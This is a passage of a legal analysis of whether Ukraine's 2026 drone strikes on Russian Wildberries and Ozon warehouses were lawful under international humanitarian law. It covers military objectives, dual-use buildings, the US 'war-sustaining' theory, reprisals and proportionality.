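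Davit Khachatryan replied in August in the Lieber Institute's analysis of the campaign. He accepts Schmitt's account of the law but argues that Ukraine has not alleged the kind of use it requires. He points out that Ukraine has never claimed that the Russian state procured equipment through the warehouses, only that a marketplace lists items with military uses. In his view, the purpose criterion excludes stock that a soldier might buy later.

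Schmitt and Khachatryan would therefore agree about a warehouse that forwards parts to the army and about one that sells to anyone, but they differ over which of these Ukraine has described. Schmitt took Zelensky to be describing the first, while Khachatryan thinks Ukraine's explanations, taken together, describe the second.

Zelensky's early statement supports Schmitt's reading. DW quotes him calling the warehouses "elements of Russian logistics" that distributed "supplies for the Russian army", which is an allegation about deliveries. Even Khachatryan accepts that Zelensky's first claims concerned the function of particular buildings. Khachatryan's objection is much stronger against what Ukrainian officials said later, when they pointed to the vests and cable on the website.

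Khachatryan also gives too much weight to state procurement. By his own account, a warehouse qualifies when equipment destined for the armed forces is passing through it. Article 52(2) does not require the state to have paid for that equipment. If a volunteer buys a box of drone motors for a named brigade, the brigade can use them just as it would use motors from the Defence Ministry. Whether anyone has committed the goods to the military while they are still in the building matters more than who paid for them.

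### The best case for Ukraine

Ukraine's best argument relies on how Russian soldiers get their equipment. Units have to buy much of it themselves, as The Kyiv Independent reported. Many conscripts also buy items such as bulletproof vests and emergency kits on Wildberries before they deploy, according to New Lines Magazine's *Ukraine's Drones Hit a Juicy Target*.

Volunteers openly buy for the army too. Meduza's *Ukraine says online retail giant Wildberries helps supply Russia’s military* (2026) examined appeals in 77 pro-war channels and online communities. Its journalists counted a post only if it linked to a specific product and made clear that the recipients were soldiers, a military hospital or a workshop supplying the front. They found 1,008 posts with Wildberries links. The number of appeals rose from 13 in the third quarter of 2022 to 513 in the first quarter of 2026.

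Some posts named the unit and the delivery point. In March 2026, a group in Sevastopol asked supporters to order netting, a soldering iron and thermal underwear for the 205th Brigade and send them to a local pickup point. The organisers promised to take the goods "directly to the fighters". Other volunteers ordered potassium permanganate for the sappers of a motorised rifle regiment, who they said needed it to make munitions for drones to drop.

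Goods ordered for a brigade are supplies on their way to a military unit, unlike stock that a soldier might buy one day. A large hub that handled such parcels every day would be doing much the same job as the warehouse that regularly forwards parts, and Ukraine could argue that this use made the hub a lawful target even without an army contract.

Supplies for the Russian army also pass through unlikely civilian organisations. Nordsint, working with Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, found procurement records showing that the Mosfilm film studio bought nearly 6 million rubles' worth of drones and electronic warfare equipment between June 2024 and October 2025. The investigation concluded that the purchases were for the armed forces.

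Ukraine can also point to a possible military gain. Yurii Fedorenko, a Ukrainian drone brigade commander, said that the Russians began rationing drone cameras, propellers and batteries after the warehouse strikes. Tsybulska (2026) reports his claim in *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target?*, an opinion piece defending the campaign. If Ukrainian planners had good reason to expect such a shortage, it would be the kind of concrete advantage that Article 52(2) requires. But nobody has confirmed the claim, and a later shortage would not show what the planners expected when they chose the targets.

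This argument is weakest on quantity. The Wildberries goods that Meduza traced were worth about 18.6 million rubles (roughly $216,000) over four years. Divided equally among about 200 logistics sites, that is about $1,100 per site for the whole period. About a fifth of the money went on medical supplies, which are a poor basis for an attack because IHL specially protects military medical services.

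Meduza's total is certainly too low, since most appeals do not name a shop and private orders leave no public record. Big hubs probably also handled more than the average site. But even if the true total were a hundred times higher, the average would be only about $27,000 per site per year.

The figure for Ozon, which the same volunteers use almost as often, is much larger. Shoppers there ordered more than 25 billion rubles' worth of military and dual-use goods in the year to July 2026, according to data obtained by the news outlet Verstka and summarised in Meduza's *Russians bought over 25 billion rubles ($290 million) in body armor* (2026). That includes nearly 605 million rubles' worth of gun stocks, which both hunters and soldiers buy. The Insider points out that the buyers and final recipients cannot be identified from the data, so the military share could be large but is unknown.

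The appeals also name pickup points but not the warehouses the parcels passed through. A parcel for Sevastopol may well have gone through the Simferopol warehouse that drones hit in July, but is less likely to have gone through St Petersburg. Ukraine could therefore have a good case for striking some warehouses and none for striking others.

A broader reading of purpose would help Ukraine more. Alcala and Nasu argue that equipment can qualify because of its latent military potential, without evidence that an army has used it. Their examples include 3D printers, since a small workshop can switch from phone cases to drone frames by loading a different file. Mark Lattimer notes in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026) that the US manual similarly refers to "intended or possible use in the future". If possible use were enough, a warehouse that sold drone motors to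 the public might qualify.

Alcala and Nasu take a more limited position. They warn against presuming that such equipment is a target, and they still require a definite advantage from destroying it. The narrower reading that Schmitt and Khachatryan share is more convincing, because so many civilian goods could be put to military use that the broader reading would leave few shops protected.

Roy.Market, a Russian site for drone parts, is relaunching as a marketplace for the military and has begun signing up sellers from Wildberries and Ozon, according to Meduza's *A Russian marketplace for drone parts is going fully military* (2026). Ukraine would have a much stronger case for attacking a warehouse that mainly sent Roy.Market orders to army units than for attacking a general retailer's hub.

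### What if the attacker is not sure?

Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, if an attacker is unsure whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The treaty gives places of worship, homes and schools as examples, but the list is not complete, and a retailer's warehouse fits the general description.

Iran's reported aim in striking Amazon's data centres was to identify their role in supporting the enemy. If Iran really did not know what that role was, it had no right to attack. Just Security stresses that an attacker must settle a target's status before the strike. Iran has not joined the Protocol, but the article describes the presumption of civilian status as the prevailing view. The article considers it more likely that Iran attacked because it suspected that its enemies might be using the buildings.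 The legal question would then be how much doubt remained.

Commanders are rarely certain, and there is no fixed percentage at which doubt becomes too great. Just Security lists several relevant factors, including the value of the target, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the commander is wrong. The same intelligence report might justify an attack on an isolated, unoccupied storage shed but not on a hall with 200 people working the night shift.

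The United States used to reject a presumption of civilian status on the grounds that it would demand more certainty than war allows. The earlier wording of its manual, quoted in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, still prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The Defense Department adopted the presumption in July 2023, as Voss (2023) describes in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*. The change may make little practical difference, since the older wording already ruled out attacking on a guess.

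Whether the Wildberries warehouses were lawful targets depends on how much doubt the Ukrainian planners had, given the information available to them. They may have had secret evidence. Israel has argued, in response to UN criticism of its attacks in Gaza, that states have no legal duty to disclose their intelligence about strikes. Ukraine's failure to publish evidence therefore does not prove that it attacked unlawfully. But if the planners had only the product listings on the website, they should have presumed that the warehouses were civilian.

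### Does one shelf make the whole building a target?

When a large logistics site has several buildings, an attacker has to assess each one separately. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where only certain tanks hold military fuel. Only those tanks can be military objectives, whatever the depot is called. A covered walkway between two buildings does not usually make them a single target.

How to treat a single building is more controversial. The majority view, shared by the United States, Israel and Denmark, is that the whole building becomes a military objective once any part of it meets the test. The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees, but wants attackers to count damage to the civilian parts when they weigh civilian harm.

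Schmitt defends a minority view in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021), written after Israel destroyed a 12-storey tower in Gaza that contained apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas occupied several floors and that destroying only those was impossible.

Schmitt argues that each floor or apartment can be a separate object if the attacker can identify the part in military use and hit it alone. Only that part is then a military objective, and the rest of the building remains civilian. If the attacker cannot do both, the whole building is a military objective, as the majority view holds. He knew of no state that had adopted his interpretation.

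Critics object that this would impose stricter limits on armies with precise weapons than on armies without them. Schmitt replies that other rules already depend on an attacker's capabilities. Lawyers in the 1950s may have accepted high-altitude bombing with unguided bombs as precise enough, but lawyers today would probably regard it as indiscriminate.

In the warehouse strikes, the two views usually lead to the same result. Suppose Ukraine knew that drone parts bound for the army were in the north corner of a hall 500 metres across. A drone that navigated as well as the best test aircraft could hit that corner, but the fire could spread to the rest of the hall. Since Ukraine could not destroy that corner alone, Schmitt's view would also allow it to treat the whole hall as the target. The result might be different if solid firewalls divided the hall, or if Ukraine had another weapon that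 could disable just one loading bay.

Under the majority view, a few racks of army-bound parts could make a 250,000-square-metre warehouse a military objective, as long as destroying the parts offered a definite advantage. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in the Yale Law Journal that decades of attacks on dual-use objects have blurred the line between military and civilian targets and put civilians at great risk. If lawyers also accept a low threshold for an effective contribution, the requirement of a definite advantage is the main safeguard against treating the whole building as a military objective because it holds a few soldiers' parcels.

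## Can a company or a war economy be a target?

By late August 2026 Ukraine had hit more than twenty Wildberries warehouses. The law required it to have evidence about each one, but Ukrainian officials and their supporters have also offered reasons that would cover every warehouse. They argue that the company serves the war, that its taxes help pay for it, that unhappy customers may push the Kremlin towards peace, and that Russia attacked Ukrainian parcel depots first. Under the prevailing reading of Additional Protocol I, none of these reasons makes a warehouse a lawful target. American doctrine gives the tax argument some support, though it supports strikes on oil more than strikes on shops.

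### Objects, not owners

In the Lieber Institute's analysis of the campaign, Davit Khachatryan argues that a company cannot be a military objective because the legal test applies to objects, not their owners. The definition in Article 52(2) covers objects that contribute to military action at the time of the attack, and a brand or a distribution network is not an object in that sense. Michael Schmitt makes the same point about whole industries in Just Security. An attacker must assess each bridge separately, even after establishing that another bridge is a military objective.

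Khachatryan also relies on Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol, which forbids attackers from treating clearly separate military objectives as a single one. The rule is aimed at the bombing of whole city districts, so it supports him only by analogy. But if an attacker may not treat several genuine military objectives in one town as a single objective, it can hardly do so with 200 warehouses of uncertain status across a country.

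The parts of some systems do belong together, as in an air defence network, where a radar finds the aircraft, a command post passes on the data and a launcher fires. The radar van carries no explosives, but it contributes to military action because of what the network does. Khachatryan contrasts this network with Wildberries' warehouses, which are linked only by a shareholder.

That understates how closely the warehouses work together. Wildberries moves stock between them, and Tsybulska argues that the whole system depends on the largest hubs. But the system delivers shopping, so disrupting it would give Ukraine a military advantage only to the extent that it also supplied the army.

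Evidence about the company as a whole is also mixed. Its rules ban uniforms, finished military gear and any weapon that civilians may not legally own, according to Meduza, yet its site had a section called "Everything for the SVO". Neither fact shows what was in the Kotovsk warehouse when it burned.

Under Khachatryan's argument, knowledge of the network could count only if military use were so common across the company's sites that a reasonable commander could conclude that a further site would be used the same way. That site could then qualify as a military objective by purpose. The evidence would have to be current and show what the warehouses do. The number of earlier strikes would not help, because hitting twenty warehouses does not show that any of them supplied the army.

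Suppose Ukrainian intelligence checked ten of the company's warehouses at random and found that all ten regularly forwarded parts to military units. It could then be 95% confident that at least 74% of the company's warehouses did so (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74), but about a quarter might still be purely civilian.

Khachatryan thinks a larger network requires more evidence. In this example, which warehouses the evidence comes from matters far more than the size of the network. Ten hubs near army bases would be a poor guide to a warehouse in St Petersburg. Ukraine would have a better argument if it knew why the sites should be alike, for instance because a contract required every regional hub to supply the local garrison.

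Sometimes the object to be assessed is smaller than a building. Articles of War divides a data centre into its structure and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications. An attacker has to evaluate each of these before deciding whether the centre is a military objective, and retaliating against "data centres" as a category omits that evaluation.

### "Long-range sanctions"

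Zelensky's phrase "long-range sanctions" makes bombing a company sound like a stronger version of freezing its bank account. Khachatryan objects that sanctions apply to companies, banks and classes of goods, while the law on attacks applies to things. When Poland sanctioned Wildberries in 2022, it described the company as Russia's largest taxpayer. The company's tax payments may be a good reason to refuse to do business with it, but they have no bearing on whether one of its buildings serves the army.

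He also warns that other states could copy the argument. Governments publish long lists of sanctioned firms that explain how each firm helps the enemy's economy, and an attacker could use such a list to choose targets. In March, Iran's Tasnim agency published a similar list of American technology companies' buildings.

But the phrase may matter less than Khachatryan suggests. On 10 May, more than two months before the first attack on Wildberries, Zelensky was already using "sanctions" to mean missile and drone strikes, according to Euromaidan Press. The slogan covers strikes on airfields as well as shops, so it is weak evidence of any legal theory about shops.

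Ukraine can lawfully act against the company itself by other means. Its cyber operation in August interrupted Wildberries' payments and customer service. Under the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law in this area, a cyber operation is an attack only if the attacker can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. Most of the manual's experts count a loss of function as damage, though some of them do so only if the equipment needs repair or replacement. Khachatryan concludes that a disruption that ended within days and left the systems intact was not an attack, so the rules on targeting did not apply.

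### The American "war-sustaining" position

A war-sustaining object supports a war only indirectly, chiefly by earning money for the state fighting it. The United States accepts that such an object can be a military objective. Its Law of War Manual uses the phrase "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" where Article 52(2) uses "military action". Under the manual, the object need not contribute to a specific operation or provide an immediate gain on the battlefield. The manual's examples include power stations and facilities for refining and distributing oil.

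The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes the manual as authoritative guidance for the department's personnel. The manual does not bind Ukraine or any other state.

The idea that a war economy can be a target goes back to the American Civil War. The Confederacy paid for almost all its arms and ammunition by selling cotton, and Union troops often attacked its cotton fields. A British-American claims commission later held that the troops had been entitled to seize and destroy the crop (Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa, 2025, *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's Interpretation of the Rules*).

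From 2015 an American-led coalition bombed the oil facilities, tanker trucks and cash stores of the Islamic State, the armed group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. Oil was one of the group's main sources of income, but its fighters also needed fuel, so some of the oil sites would have been lawful targets regardless of the revenue they produced. The cash stores are a clearer test of the American position, because cash contributes nothing to military action until someone spends it.

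Most states and commentators, including Schmitt, reject the position. One objection is that the link between revenue and fighting is too remote. Nearly every productive business in a country at war pays tax or earns foreign currency, so the same reasoning would expose bakeries and cinemas to attack. Another objection is that the military advantage is not definite, because it depends on markets, budgets and procurement decisions that may take years to affect the front.

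Many states accept some economic targets. Andemariam and colleagues quote several military manuals to show what link to military action they require. Germany's manual covers economic objectives that make an effective contribution to military action, such as transport facilities and industrial plants. Switzerland's covers factories directly linked to the activity of the armed forces. Australia's comes closer to the American view by including economic targets that "indirectly but effectively support operations", but "operations" is still narrower than the whole war effort.

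Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (2026) that the United States does not treat everything that earns revenue as a target. He quotes a former general counsel of the Defense Department, who said that each extra link between an object and military action generally makes the advantage of attacking the object less certain and more remote. On this view, an attacker has to trace the money from a particular object to the enemy's military operations.

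### Ukraine's attacks on oil

Biggerstaff applies both readings to Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil, which included at least 40 reported strikes in the first half of 2026. On 16 and 18 June, drones hit the Moscow refinery, which supplies a third of the fuel for the city and its region. A UN humanitarian official suggested to the Security Council that the refinery was a civilian object. Ukraine's representative replied that it was not, because it produced fuel for Russian tanks and combat aircraft.

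If the refinery did supply the army, Ukraine's answer is sound under either reading, because fuel is a military supply and the refinery's earnings are irrelevant. The same applies to an oil depot that Ukraine's General Staff said was supplying Russian forces in occupied territory, and to refineries in the Ryazan and Samara regions that reportedly made fuel for the army. Noone (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law in Focus*, also defends Ukraine's refinery strikes as legally different from Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid. He describes refineries and chemical plants as sustaining the Kremlin's war machine. Most lawyers would accept that defence if the plants provide fuel or explosives, but not if they provide only money.

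Civilian refineries can become lawful targets as the campaign goes on. Biggerstaff argues that once Ukraine has disabled the plants that supply the Russian army, the army becomes more likely to turn to other refineries, which might then qualify as targets by purpose, meaning their intended future use. The argument is reasonable but needs a limit, because each successful attack would otherwise help justify the next. Ukraine would need evidence that the army was going to use a particular refinery, such as a new contract or a change in rail deliveries.

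Oil for export is harder to justify as a target. The late Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of IHL, regarded all oil installations, even crude oil fields and pipelines, as military objectives by nature. On that view, an export terminal would be a military objective regardless of the revenue it earns. Most lawyers disagree, and would treat the terminal as a civilian object unless it also handled military fuel.

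Biggerstaff's position is more favourable to Ukraine. The head of Ukraine's Security Service claims that oil provides about 90% of Russia's defence budget, including 55% from exports of oil products. Two Baltic ports, Ust-Luga and Primorsk, reportedly handled nearly half of those exports. On those figures, about a quarter of the defence budget would depend on the two ports. Biggerstaff argues that such heavy dependence makes an attacker more likely to be able to prove a link between a port and military operations.

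Russia depends on oil money, but its army would not necessarily have less to spend if a port burned, because the state could borrow, cut civilian spending or export by another route. Crude exports rose in June partly because Russia could not refine the oil at home, so strikes on refineries pushed some revenue up. An attacker can predict fairly well that a burned fuel depot will deliver no fuel next week, but it can forecast next year's defence budget much less reliably. Biggerstaff himself considers the legality of the export strikes too close to call without knowing what information Ukraine had.

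### Why a retailer is different

Wildberries and Ozon together handle goods and services equivalent to about 8.5% of Russia's GDP, according to DW. That makes them important to the economy, but a sale on Wildberries contributes to a weapon at the front only through a long series of steps. A customer buys a coat, the seller and the company pay tax, the government allocates some of its revenue to the defence ministry, the ministry orders a weapon, and a factory delivers it to a unit.

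If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of passing on the effect of a strike, the strike would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of affecting the unit. For a refinery that delivers straight to the army, there is only one step, so the chance would be 80%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why the former general counsel cared about the number of steps.

The customer can also buy the coat from Ozon or a shop in town, and the state can collect tax on that sale. The treasury may therefore lose much less than Wildberries does. A state that exports oil cannot replace its lost revenue as easily when its terminals burn.

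| Object | How it helps the army | Prevailing view | American view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery that fuels the army | Supplies fuel | Military objective if its loss would disrupt supplies | Same |
| Civilian refinery that the army is about to use | Will supply fuel | Military objective by purpose, given reliable evidence | Same |
| Terminal that only exports oil | Earns money for the state | Civilian object | Possible military objective if the attacker can trace the link |
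| Warehouse that sells only to the public | Generates tax | Civilian object | Probably a civilian object, because the link is too remote |

Khachatryan argues that Ukraine has applied the American interpretation without defending it. If revenue was the reason for the warehouse strikes, Ukraine probably went further than that interpretation allows. Cotton and oil were single commodities that each earned the enemy a large share of its income, while Wildberries sells all kinds of consumer goods to Russians.

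In another version of the argument, Tsybulska expects the Russian state to rescue Wildberries, which would leave less money for the war. But she also quotes a Soviet joke in which a boy asks whether his father will drink less now that vodka costs more, and the father replies that the boy will eat less. The joke undercuts her argument because it implies that the Kremlin would protect military spending and make civilians bear the cost.

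She also cites the Allied bombing of German industry and railways in the Second World War. Her best example is the 1944 campaign against railways before the Normandy landings, but those lines could carry German troops and supplies to the front, so many of them would probably qualify as military targets under today's test even without an economic argument. Other wartime practices are poor precedents. According to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* of 2005, the modern rules reflect a shared view that some of those practices, such as the area bombing of cities, should be outlawed.

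### Can pressure to end the war be a military advantage?

Euromaidan Press reports that on 25 June 2026 Zelensky announced a 40-day operation to influence Russia "in order to press for an end to the war". The first Wildberries strikes took place within those 40 days.

The best-known legal support for counting such pressure as an advantage is the award on Eritrea and Ethiopia. The two countries fought a border war from 1998 to 2000, then set up a five-member commission to decide claims for damage. One claim concerned the Hirgigo power station in Eritrea, about ten kilometres from the port of Massawa. Two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on it on 28 May 2000, while engineers were still testing the new plant.

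A majority of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission dismissed Eritrea's claim over the Hirgigo power plant. The plant was going to replace an old one that supplied Massawa, which had a port and a naval base, so the majority held that Hirgigo contributed to military action through its intended use. Depriving the base of that power was an ordinary military advantage.

Although it did not need to, the majority added that the plant's economic importance was further evidence of a definite advantage, because Ethiopia was trying to force Eritrea to end the war. It wrote that there could be "few military advantages more evident than effective pressure to end an armed conflict".

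The remark is narrower in context. The same sentence refers to economic losses from attacks "against military objectives", so it does not mean that economic pressure alone can turn a civilian building into a target. But the majority was still deciding whether the plant was a military objective. It could not use the economic pressure to help prove that, because the pressure counted only if the plant already was one.

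The commission's president, Hans van Houtte, wrote separately that neither economic loss, nor lower morale, nor the prospect of bringing leaders to negotiate makes a civilian object a military objective. Andemariam and colleagues agree with him. They also quote the legal scholar Agnieszka Jachec-Neale, who accepts that cutting power to the naval base offered a military advantage but warns that the majority's remark could justify the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In Just Security, Schmitt objects that counting pressure to negotiate as an advantage would remove the word "military" from "military advantage".

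Andemariam and colleagues point out that Ethiopia presented no evidence of the advantage it expected from the bombing. Ethiopia maintained that its pilots had been aiming at anti-aircraft weapons near the plant, an account that the commission rejected. Andemariam and colleagues also criticise the majority for requiring no proof that the bombing influenced Eritrea's acceptance of a ceasefire three weeks later. That objection is weaker, because legality depends on the advantage an attacker could reasonably expect, not the advantage it eventually gained.

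Even the majority's reasoning would not by itself justify a Ukrainian strike on a retailer's warehouse. The warehouse would first have to serve the army in some way, as Hirgigo was going to serve the naval base. Without that connection, burning it would create economic pressure but would not be an attack on a military objective.

The pressure is also too unpredictable to be definite. In a February survey by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 67% of respondents already favoured moving to peace negotiations, according to Euromaidan Press, but the war continued. The warehouse strikes did get people's attention. Tsybulska counted 2,320 mentions of the warehouses between 18 July and 2 August in the Russian online groups her organisation monitors, more than for all of July's refinery strikes combined. But attention is a psychological effect, and people can be angry about lost parcels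 without being able to change government policy.

### When does pressure become terror?

Article 51(2) of the Protocol prohibits violence "the primary purpose of which is to spread terror among the civilian population". The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission observed that the rule implies that hostilities may terrify civilians even when nobody intends this. An otherwise lawful strike on an ammunition depot remains lawful even if it frightens people living nearby.

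The public evidence does not establish that the primary purpose of the strikes was to spread terror. Robert Brovdi's aim of disrupting Russians' peacetime comfort is some evidence of a psychological purpose, but disrupting comfort is different from spreading terror, and Ukraine also gave military and economic reasons. Schmitt initially found it plausible that Ukraine had adopted Russia's tactic of attacking civilians to sow terror, but Zelensky's claim that the warehouses supplied drone parts complicated that assessment.

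Deliberately attacking a civilian warehouse breaks the rule of distinction, whether the attacker wants to frighten people, reduce tax revenue or inconvenience shoppers. But if a warehouse was supplying the army, a commander's hope that its loss would also change public opinion would not by itself make the attack illegal.

### Does it matter that Russia did it first?

Tsybulska first defends the strikes on Wildberries as Ukraine's response in kind to Russian attacks on Nova Poshta. She counts at least nine attacks on the company's terminals and branches between May and July 2026. A senior official also described the Wildberries strikes as retaliation, and in October Zelensky used similar language about Yandex.

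Retaliation is not a legal justification in itself, and Article 52(1) of the Protocol bans reprisals against civilian objects whatever the enemy has done. Some states qualified their acceptance of this ban when they joined the Protocol. Britain's reservation is the most explicit. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian objects in breach of the Protocol, Britain claims a right to respond with measures that the Protocol would otherwise forbid, solely to make the enemy stop. It must first formally warn the enemy, and the decision must come from the highest level of government. Germany, Italy, France and Egypt made more general statements about responding to violations. Neither Russia nor Ukraine reserved a right of reprisal, and neither can rely on Britain's reservation.

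Customary law is less settled, and even the International Committee of the Red Cross has not claimed that it bans all reprisals against civilian objects. But Schmitt sets out strict conditions for any reprisal that custom might still permit:

- The victim must demand that the enemy stop its unlawful conduct, warn it that a reprisal may follow and give it a chance to comply.
- Other ways of making the enemy obey the law must have failed.
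- The response must be proportionate, and a very senior authority must approve it.
- Only the state that suffered the violation may respond, and only against the state responsible.

The last condition rules out many acts of revenge. Iran cannot justify attacking a desalination plant in Kuwait by pointing to an American violation. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy an Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt argues that the United States could not call this a reprisal, because it was not the victim of Iran's unlawful conduct. The United States could attack a bridge or power plant only if that structure was a military objective.

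Ukraine was at least responding to the state that had attacked it. On 10 May Zelensky also warned that a Russian return to full-scale warfare would bring "immediate and tangible" consequences. But he did not demand an end to attacks on parcel depots or threaten reprisals against retailers, so his warning would be weak support for a reprisal even if the Protocol allowed one.

Calling the strikes reprisals would also undermine Ukraine's main defence, that the warehouses were military objectives because they supplied the Russian army. A reprisal is an act that would otherwise be unlawful, so Ukraine would be conceding that the warehouses were civilian objects.

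Nova Poshta raises a similar difficulty. Meduza reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have classified Russia's attacks on the company's depots as war crimes. If a general willingness to deliver goods to soldiers were enough to make a Wildberries warehouse a lawful target, Russia could make the same argument about a Nova Poshta terminal. Ukraine can avoid that conclusion by showing that a particular Wildberries warehouse did something for the Russian army that the Nova Poshta terminals did not do for Ukraine's.

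## What must an attacker check, and can a drone out of contact do it?

Suppose Ukraine had solid evidence that one Wildberries warehouse was forwarding drone parts to a Russian brigade, and that burning it would interrupt the supply. The warehouse would be a military objective, but attacking it could still be unlawful. The planners would also have to weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions to reduce it. Some of these duties are harder to carry out with a drone that flies for hours out of contact.

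### Weighing the harm in advance

The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are forecasts, so the legality of an attack depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how it turned out. A strike could be unlawful even if nobody died, if that was only because the workers happened to be outside, while one that killed fifty people because of a gas tank that nobody could have known about could be lawful.

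The treaty sets no ratio of lives to military gain. According to Georgetown Law's *The Principle of Proportionality*, an accuser has to show that no reasonable commander could plausibly have considered the attack proportionate. That standard covers clearly disproportionate attacks but allows for honest disagreement about others.

### A staffed warehouse at night

The strikes on Kotovsk and Elektrostal on the first night of the campaign killed eight workers. Meduza's *They pried the gates open with their hands* (2026) reports 25 injured at Kotovsk and 61 at Elektrostal. The Russian authorities reported the sum of these, 86, to the UN, so their figure probably covers only these two attacks.

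Before drones hit the Ozon centre in Chapaevsk in the early hours of 22 August, a planner could have known that such warehouses work around the clock with hundreds of people inside, and could have expected a fast-spreading fire. The company evacuated more than 500 employees when the drones hit, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine hits Russia’s Ozon for the first time*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 400 people are inside a warehouse. All of them survive if they leave before the first impact, and 2% die if they don't. With a 75% chance of a timely evacuation, there is a one-in-four chance of eight deaths, or two deaths on average. If the chance of a timely evacuation is 50%, the average rises to four, so the forecast depends heavily on how likely the alarm is to get people out in time.

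The forecast should also have changed during the campaign. Deaths became much rarer after the first two sites, probably because managers had begun to evacuate in time. By August an attacker could reasonably expect few deaths at a large hub, but not none. A Ukrainian strike on Ozon's site in Belgorod killed a deaf 16-year-old, whom a siren alone could not have warned, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian e-commerce site bans teenage warehouse workers* (2026).

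Whether two expected deaths are excessive depends on what the fire would achieve. Destroying thousands of drone motors that a brigade needed that week might justify the risk, but destroying 20 radios that it could reorder the same afternoon almost certainly would not.

An attacker must also consider people outside the warehouse. On the same night in July, drone debris set fire to a kindergarten in Elektrostal and a drone hit a residential building in Vladimir, according to WNYC's *8 killed and more than 60 wounded in Ukrainian drone attack*. A week later, falling debris burned a car park at the Yekaterinburg hub but left the warehouse intact, according to NeMoskva's *Wildberries Wild Card* (2026). Russian crews decide where to shoot drones down, but Ukraine knows that they intercept most of its drones, so it can foresee that many will fall away from the target.

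That risk adds up over a campaign. If air defences shoot down 14 of the 20 drones in a raid, and each wreck has a 1-in-200 chance of killing someone, the raid has about a 7% chance of causing at least one death from debris. Meduza reports that journalists and analysts had counted 23 damaged or destroyed Wildberries warehouses by late August. Over 23 raids of that size, the chance of at least one death from debris would be about 80% (1 − 0.995^322). Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so every attack in a campaign could be proportionate even if the campaign as a whole is very likely to kill bystanders.

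### Do the civilian goods inside count?

Lawyers agree that a commander must weigh expected harm to the workers, but they disagree about damage to the civilian stock. Just Security's article on the Amazon data centres sets out both positions. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot strike only the military part of a building, the whole building is a military objective, and the attacker need not weigh damage to its civilian parts. The Red Cross is the most prominent defender of the opposing view, that the attacker must weigh that damage and take feasible steps to limit it.

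The difference can be very large for a warehouse. At Semko's rate of about 310,000 rubles of stock per square metre, a 100,000-square-metre warehouse holds goods worth 31 billion rubles, or roughly $375 million. On the Red Cross's view, a commander who wants to burn $1 million of drone parts has to weigh that gain against the loss of the other goods. On the American view, the commander doesn't have to consider that loss. If the workers have already left, the strike's legality may depend almost entirely on which view is right.

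Even under the American view, a lawyer could accept that the whole hall is a target and still count a crate of toys inside it as civilian damage. The usual examples given for that view are apartments in a tower and servers fixed into a data centre, which form part of the building. The crate is a separate object that belongs to a seller.

### How far do knock-on effects count?

A fire can also harm people who were never near the warehouse, which lawyers call a reverberating effect. Lieber Institute's *Where the Environment Sits* describes a growing consensus that attackers must consider foreseeable reverberating effects when weighing harm and choosing precautions. Just Security gives the example of a power cut, which can interrupt hospital care, water purification and sewage treatment.

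Only certain kinds of harm count, however. The Lieber Institute's *The Kerch Strait Bridge Attack, Retaliation, and International Law* argues that disrupted travel, trade and supplies from an attack on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea don't count unless they foreseeably lead to death, injury or damage to objects. Just Security similarly concludes that people in Dubai who couldn't access their bank accounts suffered no relevant harm unless the disruption eventually had physical consequences, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's loss of function can count as harm by itself.

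On this reading, the ruined sellers, late parcels and higher prices don't count in the weighing, although they are probably the effects most Russians noticed. Loss of access to medicines might count. Litvinova (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russia’s Amazon rival’s warehouses hit military supply chain* that Wildberries has an "E-Pharmacy" page, so a planner should ask whether a fire could leave patients without a drug they couldn't get elsewhere. That probably wouldn't happen in a town with ordinary pharmacies. Illness caused by smoke would also count, and the Elektrostal warehouse burned for three days.

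Serious knock-on harm is easier to foresee from an attack on a power grid. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition disrupted nearly all of Iraq's grid to cut electricity to military sites. Human Rights Watch questioned the legality of those attacks partly because of their effect on the water supply, according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Power Infrastructure under International Humanitarian Law*.

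Data centres are more like the grid than a shop's depot, because civilians rely on the services they run. The strikes on Yandex affected glucose monitors, and people in Kyiv need the internet for missile warnings. But outsiders can rarely find out which services a particular data centre runs, so the harm from a strike is harder to foresee.

### Verification, weapons and timing

Article 57 of the Protocol lists the precautions an attacker must take. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Attackers must give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and their duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after launch.

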